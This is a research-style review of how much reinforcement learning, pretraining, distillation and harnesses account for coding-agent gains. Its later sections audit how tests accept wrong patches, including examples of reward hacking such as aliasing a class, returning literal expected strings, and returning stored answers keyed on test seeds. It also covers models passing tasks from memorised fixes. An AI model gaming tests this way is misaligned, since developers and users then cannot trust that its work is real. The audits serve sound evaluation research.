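A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it could never solve before, or that it succeeds more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The scores in the table are all pass@1.

Suppose a benchmark contains ten bugs. Before RL, a model has a 10% chance of fixing each of six bugs on any attempt, and no chance of fixing the other four. Its average pass@1 is 0.6 × 0.10 = 6%. Its pass@100 is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰), or almost exactly 60%, because a hundred attempts are practically certain to include a success on each of the six. If RL raises the chance on those six bugs to 60%, pass@1 rises sixfold to 36%, but pass@100 stays at 60%. The table adds two other possible outcomes:

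| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL: six bugs, 10% chance each | 6% | 39% | 60% |
| More reliable: the same six, 60% each | 36% | 60% | 60% |
| Narrower: five of the six, 90% each, and the sixth lost | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Broader: seven bugs, 50% each | 35% | 70% | 70% |

The narrower model looks best when each model gets one attempt and worst when each gets a hundred. Researchers estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from n attempts, of which c succeed, as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

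The distinction is partly a matter of degree. If a model fixes a bug once in 10,000 attempts, no user would say it can fix the bug, and a hundred attempts would probably all fail. RL that raised the rate to one in two would be valuable even if the model already had the ability in some sense. Comparing models with unlimited attempts would be meaningless, because even picking tokens at random would eventually produce any program.

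### The dispute over mathematics

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models. On mathematics, the RL-trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem (pass@1), in some cases by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

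Yue and colleagues also found that the starting models gave high probabilities to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote. They concluded that RL made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of those solutions. Distillation could widen that range by supplying ways of reasoning from a stronger model.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k also counts attempts in which a model reasons badly but still gets the right number, which becomes more likely over hundreds of attempts. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so a language model judged the reasoning and the researchers checked some of its judgments.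 On this measure, a 32B model trained with RL outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024.

They also showed why rewarding only the answer can favour sound reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. For a large group of attempts, GRPO's average advantage is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.4, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the averages are +0.72 and −0.48. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common whenever it is more likely than unsound reasoning to give the right answer. This holds only if the model already reasons soundly some of the time, so it is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that RL strengthens what the model can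 already do.

Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection about lucky answers. They read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that the starting model rarely got right, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. Wen and colleagues' check covers far more solutions but depends on how fairly the judge marks them. Starting models often write untidy answers, and a judge that marked these too harshly would favour the RL-trained model.

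### The evidence on code and agents

The objection about lucky answers is weaker for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues tested two coding models, including a 7B model trained on 12,000 competition problems, and again found that the base model overtook the RL-trained one at large k. Wen and colleagues cite a conflicting 2025 result from a different Chen team, whose RL-trained model kept its advantage on LiveCodeBench v6. One explanation they mention is that earlier RL runs were too short for the models to explore much.

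In experiments on competition problems by Li and colleagues, the gains in percentage points were largest on easy problems. With their improved version of GRPO, the 1.7B model rose from 55.2% to 73.3% on easy problems, from 7.2% to 14.4% on medium ones and from 0.9% to 2.2% on hard ones. On hard LeetCode problems, it scored zero before and after training. GRPO gets no training signal from problems the model never solves, so progress on them has to come from what the model learns on easier ones.

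Results from agents on repository tasks give more support to the view that RL extends a model's range. In the experiment by Mohsin and colleagues, SFT and RL together raised pass@1 by 11.1 points, from 31.9% to 43.0%, and pass@8 by 14.0 points, from 46.7% to 60.7%. SFT accounted for 4.4 points of the pass@8 gain and RL for the other 9.6. Kim and colleagues report that FrogNano's lead over its starting model did not shrink as they increased the number of attempts to eight, which they take as evidence of new ability. But eight attempts are too few to settle this, because Yue and colleagues saw starting models overtake the RL-trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

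Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, allowed 64 attempts, but tested agents that search for information rather than write code. They trained two copies of a 7B model on the same 200 questions, one with GRPO and the other with SFT on expert solutions. Some test questions needed two separate searches. Others needed a sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each kind a model solved at least once in 64 attempts:

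| Problems | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extends what agents can do when one step depends on the result of another, but the evidence is thin. On the sequential questions, the RL-trained model solved five that the starting model had missed and missed one that it had solved. If each of those six differences were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. The difference between RL and SFT, nine questions against one, is harder to attribute to chance. They also found that RL mainly made the model favour some of its existing strategies, especially in how it used the information it found, so a model may solve new problems without learning an entirely new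 method.

Distillation can have a much larger effect at high k. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) trained a 4B model on rollouts from the 30B Qwen 3 Coder. The trained model solved 26.8% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 60.2% with a hundred, while the ordinary Qwen 3 4B Instruct solved 4.0% and 25.1%. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' claim that a stronger teacher can widen the range of problems a model can solve, although some of the difference may come from learning to operate the harness.

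### Gains from meaningless rewards

An improvement after reinforcement learning does not prove that the model learned from the content of the rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math and similar models improved substantially on mathematics even with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes versions of the experiment that reward each answer with a probability of 50% regardless of correctness, reward only wrong answers, or reward answers that match a common wrong answer.

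A model should learn nothing from random rewards. Right and wrong answers are equally likely to receive a positive advantage, so without clipping, the updates would average to zero. The improvement must therefore have come from something other than the reward.

One explanation is that the models had seen the test questions during pretraining, and that almost any RL could prompt them to recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results to this contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces the effect to particular layers of the network, but it assumes the model had already seen every question whose answer changed from wrong to right, which is part of what it sets out to explain.

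*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation, using training data that is not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. It argues that with random rewards, clipped updates mainly change the model's entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread across its possible outputs. Lower entropy could raise scores simply because the model gives its most likely answer more often, and that answer is usually right.

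These experiments concerned mathematics, and the before-and-after scores for coding do not include a comparison with random rewards. Some evidence suggests that the content of the tests matters. Liu and colleagues got better results from training on the same tasks after making the tests stricter, and Li and colleagues report that a more accurate grader improved training on competition problems. Memorisation is harder to rule out on SWE-bench Verified, because leading models had seen some of its problems. Arctic-SWE's gain of 13.3 points on SWE-bench Pro makes memorisation a less likely explanation for its results, unless those problems had leaked too.

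## How much of the 2024–2026 coding gains does it explain?

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% to 80.9% between August 2024 and February 2026, a gain of 47.7 percentage points. The experiments with a fixed starting model don't show how much of this gain came from RL, because most of them used small models. The leading models of 2026 had more RL than those of 2024, but they also had newer training data, longer reasoning and better harnesses, and many developers had trained on the output of other models.

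### Why a single percentage may not exist

Suppose a weak pretrained model solves 10% of a set of bugs without RL and 25% with it, while a stronger one solves 20% without RL and 50% with it. A developer who improves the pretraining and adds RL gains 40 points in total:

| | Without RL | With RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pretrained model | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Strong pretrained model | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
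| Gain from better pretraining | 10 points | 25 points | |

If the developer adds RL first, RL contributes 15 points and better pretraining contributes 25. If the developer improves pretraining first, pretraining contributes 10 points and RL contributes 30. RL therefore explains 38% or 75% of the same 40-point gain, depending on the order.

The two answers differ because 15 of the 40 points appear only when both changes are present (50 − 25 − 20 + 10 = 15). Averaging over the two orders gives RL 22.5 points, or 56%, but this only divides the shared 15 points equally. Comparing ratios instead makes the order irrelevant, because better pretraining doubles the score in both columns and RL multiplies it by 2.5 in both rows. But a rise from 1% to 2% then counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%.

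In practice, the shared part might be small. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, combined seven model recipes with seven text collections, dating from 2019 to 2025. Adding separate effects for recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores. At the largest scale tested, better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by 3.7. If the two were independent, together they would cut it by a factor of 44, but the measured improvement from both was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. So even here the gains overlap when measured as saved computation. The experiment covered only the pretraining of small models, so it doesn't show how pretraining and RL combine.

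RL can also improve the other ingredients. Kourabi and Patel report that AI developers reuse rollouts from their RL environments in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final SFT and RL. Alibaba used an earlier model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to clean and rewrite the training text for Qwen3-Coder, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3-Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date*. An apparent improvement in pretraining may therefore depend on an earlier model's post-training.

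Researchers also can't subtract the other known causes and credit RL with the rest. Existing estimates of software progress, meaning gains from better algorithms and data rather than more computation, do not fully capture post-training, according to a post in Epoch AI's newsletter. Its author guesses that software progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) excludes RL with verifiable rewards from its efficiency estimates, describing it as an important change that a figure for saved computation doesn't capture.

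### Did OpenAI keep the same base model?

OpenAI's frontier models may allow a comparison in which the base model stays fixed. According to Kourabi and Patel, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, and post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and GPT-5 scored 74.9% a year later. If the claim is right, none of that 41.7-point rise came from a new pretraining run.

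OpenAI does not disclose which base model each product uses. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* infers it from prices and from knowledge cutoffs, the dates the models' training text ends. It considers two models with different cutoffs very unlikely to share a base. In the online discussion *What is o3's base model?*, one participant notes that o3-mini has the same late-2023 cutoff as GPT-4o and o1. Another replies that OpenAI's small models may have separate bases, so this is weak evidence about the full o3. OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 counts against the claim that they share a base, since o3 had fresher training data. But OpenAI could have added newer text to the old base in mid-training, so a shared base remains possible but unconfirmed.

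Even if this is true, RL may not have produced all 41.7 points. Mid-training, SFT and longer reasoning could also have raised the score without a new base model, and the two scores probably came from different harnesses.

Kourabi and Patel say that other companies, namely Anthropic, xAI and especially Google, gained a lot from larger pretraining runs. They estimate that Google used less than 5% as much computation to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it, and that Alibaba's Qwen team uses about 5%. But a small amount of computation can still have a large effect. Arctic-SWE's gain of 14.6 points took one machine with eight GPUs.

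### What better pretraining adds

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, tests whether pretraining still matters after RL. Cursor continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on code, using three different amounts of computation, then gave each version the same small round of SFT and the same RL run. The versions that were better at predicting the text of Cursor's own codebase before RL earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps.

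This supports the idea that RL builds on pretraining rather than making it redundant. However, Cursor compared only scores after RL, which correspond to the "With RL" column in the invented example. Without matching scores from before RL, one cannot tell whether the better-pretrained versions gained more from RL or just kept the lead they already had. The comparison also involves only three versions of one model.

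Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, using continued pretraining followed by RL. During RL, both the average score and the best score among several attempts rose on tasks kept out of training, which is further evidence that RL can do more than make a model's existing successes more frequent. But Cursor rewarded concise code and good style as well as correctness, and penalised habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. Some of RL's contribution to Composer 2 may therefore not come from execution feedback.

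*daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes mid-training aimed at repository work. It turned millions of pull requests into training examples that present the issue and the relevant files, followed by the edits in order. These examples contain 68.6 billion tokens and were made without running any code. Another 3.1 billion tokens came from an agent working in real environments, including test results and failed attempts. After post-training, models built on the general-purpose Qwen2.5 scored 56.1% on SWE-bench Verified at 32 billion parameters and 58.5% at 72 billion. About 96% of the mid-training tokens came from examples made without execution, although the remainder may have had an outsized effect.

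In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues more broadly that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, though he says he offers no detailed evidence. Epoch AI's newsletter describes the argument as plausible, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, but that spending includes RL environments. A task with tests is both training data and a source of rewards, so "better data" and "more RL" partly describe the same purchases.

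### Do distilled agents copy the gains of RL?

Some strong coding agents have had no RL of their own. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 23.2% to 52.6% on SWE-bench Verified with SFT alone. Their training set of about 18,000 rollouts accounted for 25.6 of the 29.4 points. The other 3.8 came from starting with easier tasks and from not training the model to imitate steps that led to errors. Execution feedback still contributed, because the teacher model ran code as it worked and tests then sorted its rollouts. Most of the rollouts in the training set passed every test. The rest found the faulty file but did not fix it, and including them added 1.2 points in one comparison.

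Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, used less execution feedback. They first trained models on 300,000 rollouts in which the teacher could read and edit a project but not run it, then on about 13,000 in which it could also run the code. Neither stage used test results as rewards or to select rollouts in which the teacher had solved the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 54.5% after the first stage and 60.8% after the second, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% and 52.7%. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 62.2% after both stages.

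Both projects used the same teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B. In a passage that Willison quotes, its developers describe training it by RL on real-world programming tasks, with a system that can run 20,000 environments at once. The students could therefore have inherited skills that RL produced in the teacher, so their scores do not show that coding progress did not need RL. But not everything the teacher knew can be credited to RL, because the model was also trained on 7.5 trillion tokens of text, 70% of them code.

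On-policy distillation, in which the student makes the attempts and the teacher scores them, brings distillation closer to RL. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to repository tasks. In one version, each token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is log 2, or +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. Each token gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same one. The student still runs code and reads the output, but whether its patch passes the tests doesn't affect the update.

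He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,000 tasks with the larger Qwen3.6-27B as teacher:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 57.9% | 35.9% |
| SFT on the teacher's rollouts, including failures | 54.8% | 34.5% |
| RL, as reported for the UniAgent system | 59.2% | not given |
| On-policy distillation, scoring the student's likeliest tokens | 60.5% | 39.4% |
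| On-policy distillation, scoring only the chosen token | 61.7% | 37.9% |

On-policy distillation did better than the RL result, but RL was not part of the controlled comparison. The SFT version was also weaker than it could have been, because He and colleagues deliberately kept the teacher's failed rollouts. They note that when companies use on-policy distillation to combine several specialised teachers, those teachers are usually trained with RL.

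Distillation explains nearly all of the improvement in a student that copies a strong teacher. But without RL, the teacher might have been weaker, and the student would then have improved less.

### Running code and reasoning longer at use

Ludwig and colleagues measured the value of execution feedback during a task by testing agents in the same harness with and without the ability to run code:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, no execution | With execution | Difference in points |
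|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.5% | 80.2% | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56.9% | 71.3% | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 59.4% | 69.6% | 10.2 |
| SWE-Hero-32B | 57.7% | 62.2% | 4.5 |

MiniMax-M2.5 does far better without running anything than GPT-4o did in 2024 with a full harness, so most of the improvement since then can't come from running tests during the task. The difference between a model's scores with and without execution is only a rough measure of how much execution helps. It may be too large because a model trained to run code may work badly when it can't. Memorization has the opposite effect, since a model that has memorized a published fix from its training data doesn't need to run anything.

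Longer reasoning is harder to separate from RL. Toby Ord tried to do so in October 2025 by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and read off the score it would get with as few tokens as the base model. The distance between that score and the base model's own is the gain from RL at equal length. Ord attributed the rest to longer reasoning:

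| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to RL and half to extra reasoning. They used the reasoning model's score with its thinking turned off to estimate the effect of RL alone. Ord objected that even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as the base model, so the half attributed to RL included some extra reasoning.

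Ord's own split has the same problem as the invented example. He says that RL taught the model to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Without the RL, much of the gain from longer reasoning would probably disappear too. His figures are useful for working out what customers pay for an improvement, because longer reasoning costs money at every use, but they don't imply that RL caused only 8% to 37% of the improvement.

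The split may also not apply to coding. Ord compared two models from one company, on mathematics and science questions that need no tools. A coding agent spends many of its tokens reading files and running commands, and RL sometimes makes it quicker. Cursor, for instance, penalises long rollouts so that Composer 2 finishes easy tasks quickly but can work longer on hard ones. Tao and colleagues found that raising the turn limit stopped helping at around 100 to 140 turns.

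Making several attempts and choosing one helps more. SWE-Lego's score rose from 52.6% to 58.8% when a trained model chose among 16 attempts. Song and colleagues' SWE-Master agent, which had gained 3.6 points from RL, gained another 9.4 when a language model ranked eight attempts, reaching 70.8%. These gains need no further training of the agent. Some published scores rely on such methods, so comparing a single-attempt score with a best-of-several score would lead readers to attribute to training gains that came from extra computation when the agent was run.

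### Harnesses and leaked problems

Better harnesses account for some of the gains, as the results for GPT-4 and FrogNano's starting model showed. But a harness's effect depends partly on how well it suits the model, and developers now train their models in the harness they will sell. For these products, the effects of the harness and the RL can't be separated and added together.

The 47.7 points may overstate the real improvement because some SWE-bench Verified problems had leaked, which led OpenAI to stop using the benchmark. Cursor also says the benchmark no longer separates models well. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scores 73.3%, close to GPT-5's 74.9%, although broader tests show a larger difference. The median reference fix is 7 to 10 lines long, compared with 181 lines in Cursor's private benchmark.

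Agents can also find the answer during the test by looking up the later fix in the project's version history. When Tao and colleagues removed that history, their teacher model's success rate on 100 training tasks fell only from 31% to 30%, so this shortcut made little difference there. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much memorised fixes raise scores across the leading models. Memorised fixes come from pretraining, but RL could make a model more likely to reproduce them, so it is hard to divide even the false part of the gain between pretraining and RL.

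### Does the timing fit?

In an earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024. The best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after that month than before. OpenAI introduced o1 in September, too late to have caused a change in April.

The date may be less precise than it sounds. Two connected trend lines can't reproduce the jump in scores that came with reasoning models, so the best fit may place the bend before the jump. In Epoch AI's 2026 comparison, several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted the measures that showed acceleration well, and a smooth curve has no starting date to match with a cause. Better data or larger pretraining runs could also have sped up progress before o1. The timing is compatible with a large role for RL but is weak evidence for one.

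A comparison with work that is hard to check would be more informative. If RL with verifiable rewards drove the acceleration, coding and mathematics should have sped up more than, say, legal advice or essay writing. Epoch AI warns that such work may not have sped up as much, but none of its four measures tests this. The evidence from coding is mixed, since scores on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate. Mathematics and coding also do not always advance together. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. Both fields have automatic checks, so having them cannot be the only thing that determines progress.

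### A plausible range

A reasonable estimate is that between a third and three-quarters of the leading models' rise on SWE-bench Verified would be missing if nobody had used RL. This includes gains from the longer reasoning that RL made useful and from the skills that other models acquired by distillation. The lower end is close to Arctic-SWE's 14.6 points, which would be 31% of the 47.7-point rise. The upper end is below OpenAI's 41.7 points, which would be 87%, because some of that gain must come from mid-training, harnesses and other changes even if the base model stayed the same. The range is a judgement based on two imperfect figures, the first from a very small model and the second from an unconfirmed claim. The share due to execution feedback alone is smaller, because some RL rewards come from learned judges or style rules.

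Within that range, RL and the reasoning it enables probably contribute the most to the leading models' gains, with better pretraining and data close behind. That order could easily be reversed at a company such as Google. Harnesses and the ability to run code when the model is in use come third. For small open models, distillation contributes the most, followed by the choice of starting model, and RL usually adds less than either.

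A developer with access to its own older models could narrow the range with four training runs. It would take one pretrained model from 2024 and one from 2026, and put each through the developer's current post-training, once with RL and once without. It would then test all four resulting models in the same harness on new, private problems, with short and long reasoning, and with and without the ability to run code. Comparing the 16 scores would show how much each change contributes on its own and how much depends on a combination. The hard part would be keeping the output of RL-trained models out of the training data for the versions without RL, since the 2026 model may already have absorbed some of it in pretraining.

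A smaller experiment would show whether distilled agents' skills come from RL. Researchers would take a teacher model saved before and after its RL training and have both versions attempt the same tasks. They would then train two identical student models, one on each version's rollouts, using the same number of rollouts for each. The difference between the students' scores would be the part of the gain that came from the teacher's RL training.

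## How often do tests accept wrong code or reject right code?

Tests can accept a wrong program (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Audits from 2026 found both errors in widely used collections of repository tasks, often in at least a fifth of the tasks. Of the solutions that ordinary training rewarded, a much smaller share was wrong, roughly 2% to 10%.

### What the errors do to the reward

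Suppose 20% of a model's rollouts are correct, and the tests pass all of these and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 rollouts, 20 correct and 8 wrong ones earn the reward, so 29% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If p is the share of rollouts that are correct, a the share of wrong rollouts that pass and r the share of correct rollouts that fail, then:

wrong share of rewards = (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p(1 − r)]

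The table keeps a at 10%:

| Correct rollouts | Wrong share of rewards, no false rejections | Wrong share, if half the correct rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 79% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% |
| 50% | 9% | 17% |
| 80% | 2% | 5% |

A given set of tests accepts the most wrong code when the model is weak or the tasks are hard, because more of the attempts are wrong.

In GRPO, these errors affect the weight updates. If a group of eight contains one correct patch and the tests also accept one wrong patch, both get an advantage of +1.73. With accurate tests, the correct patch would have got +2.65 and the wrong one −0.38. If the group contains three correct patches and the tests accept only one of them, the other two get −0.38, the same as the wrong patches. If the tests reject every correct patch, the model learns nothing from the task.

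The rates in the formula are shares of rollouts, but most audits count faulty tasks. An audit typically marks a task as faulty if a single wrong patch passes the tests, even if they would reject nearly every other wrong patch.

### What an attacker can get past the tests

Liu and colleagues, who developed Arctic-SWE, checked whether tests would accept deliberately wrong fixes. They took 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE and kept the 17,861 whose tests failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch. For each task, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B wrote fixes that a competent programmer might try but that did not solve the problem, then scored them with the grader used in training. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, at least one such fix earned the full reward.

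One of these tasks comes from Amaranth, a Python toolkit for designing digital hardware. Python 3.11 had renamed a class from `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, and the task was to rename Amaranth's own version to match. The agent added one line, `EnumType = EnumMeta`, which makes the new name point to the old class without renaming it. All 20 tests passed because they check little more than whether something called `EnumType` can be imported. In a task from Pillow, an image library, a patch that returned an image unchanged earned full reward because the only decisive test calls the function that should invert the image but doesn't check the result.

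Such tests usually come from pull requests, where programmers write them to protect a correct fix they already have from later changes, and have little reason to guard against wrong fixes that nobody has proposed. Scale-SWE had the highest rate of false acceptance, 35.5%, although its developers had a model write each issue description to match the tests. This helps the description cover everything the tests require, but the tests may still miss much of what it asks for.

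The 30% figure is uncertain because the agent itself judged which fixes were wrong, and Liu and colleagues did not rerun the fixes to check its reports. When they later used the same model to strengthen the tests for the 5,351 tasks, it classified the tests for 281 of them as adequate after all. The figure could also be too low, because the agent may have missed wrong fixes that would have passed the tests.

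*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used a stricter procedure on 49 problems from SWE-bench Verified. A model wrote up to three patches per problem that were meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. For each patch that passed, another model wrote a short script that ran the patched code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared its behaviour with that of the gold patch. According to the paper's November 2026 version, Claude Sonnet 4 produced, for 11 of the 49 problems (22.4%), a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the gold patch. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 28 or 29 problems in each of three runs, an average of 57.8%.

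The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and also on the information the attacker has. Both models could read the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, which a model in training normally can't. Without the gold patch, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%.

A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch may also be a valid alternative. The two attackers' rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if only differences on inputs described in the issue are counted. Some patches were clearly wrong, such as one that returned the literal text the test expected, `memoryview`, for any object of that type. But in the runs without the gold patch, 31% of the passing patches were the gold patch itself, so counting every passing attack as a wrong patch would overstate how often the tests accept wrong code. Sonnet 5.5 may have memorised these fixes, or the shortest patch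 that passes may be the right one.

The sample is small and covers only two projects, the web framework Django and the astronomy library Astropy, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole.

### What ordinary training rewards

A model in training normally tries to solve the task, so it may never write the wrong patches that an attacker would. To see what tests reward in practice, Rajan examined the rollouts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers trained it by SFT on rollouts that passed the tests in SWE-smith, so the tests determined what the model learned to imitate, much as a reward would.

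Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the gold patches, leaving out any that were identical. Of these, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on an input described in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the wrong fixes and marked 32 others as wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either model's judgment is enough. No person reviewed these cases.

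Some of the wrong patches look like incomplete attempts. One was meant to load all 589 of a library's lexers (components that split source code into its parts) but loaded only 400. Others were fitted more to the tests than to the task, including one that checked for the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers. In 15 of the harmless cases, the model's patch followed the issue description more closely than the gold patch did, so the gold patch isn't always the best standard.

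For three collections, there are figures for both attacks and ordinary attempts. The attack rates for R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench V2 come from Liu and colleagues, and all the other figures come from Rajan:

| Tasks | Tasks on which an attacker got a wrong patch accepted | Passing patches from ordinary attempts judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 28.1% of 3,515 | 5.4% of 485 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 21.8% of 5,308 | 2.3% of 384 |
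| DeepSWE benchmark | 8.0% of 112 | 0.9% of 1,344 |

The DeepSWE patches come from five leading models on a public leaderboard, and the others come from published training rollouts. The two columns measure different things on different samples, so their ratio is meaningless. But in each collection, many more tasks were open to attack than ordinary attempts suggest. A model that understands the Amaranth issue will probably rename the class, even though the tests would also accept the alias.

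The 6.9% also implies a low rate of false acceptance per attempt. If 30% of the attempts behind the SWE-smith rollouts were correct and all of these passed, the formula gives *a* as about 3%. However, these figures come from rollouts sampled at one point, and a model could earn many more false rewards if RL taught it to look for weak tests.

### Correct code that fails

The main evidence on false rejection comes from two OpenAI audits of benchmarks. In the first, OpenAI took 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other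 faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It is 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and there could be more among the problems OpenAI did not review.

In one case, users of Pylint, a program that checks Python code, wanted its diagram tool to read type hints. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The benchmark's description doesn't mention that name, so a working solution that calls the function something else makes the tests crash. In another case, a pull request to SymPy fixed three problems with a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

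A model can still pass such a task if it guesses the missing detail or has memorized it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One, from Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from Django's release notes in its chain of thought. In training, a task like this would reward memory of the project's history over skill at repairing code.

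The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, including those with tests that are too weak as well as those with tests that are too strict. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

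Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models were already passing 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every solution. They must have passed many of the broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were weak, they guessed the hidden requirements or they had found the original fix.

Liu and colleagues tested for false rejection in training tasks by having their agent write fixes that it considered correct but that differed from the gold patch. The tests rejected such a fix on 3,143 of the 17,861 tasks, or 17.6%. In one task, the issue was that the help text of Microsoft's Azure Linux agent left out an option. The agent added the option, but the test failed because it required the function to return the text instead of printing it, a difference the user would not have noticed.

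Liu and colleagues found more false acceptance than false rejection in their audit, while OpenAI's engineers found relatively few weak tests in SWE-bench Pro. The results probably differ partly because the methods did. OpenAI's review relied heavily on models' attempts and failures, which reveal overly strict tests. Missing checks are much harder to notice without writing a wrong patch and running the tests on it.

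### Do faulty tests harm training?

Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit and another on 7,500 that had passed only the standard checks. Each source contributed equally to both sets. Snowflake reports that the model trained on the audited tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints, by 1.3 to 7.5 percentage points.

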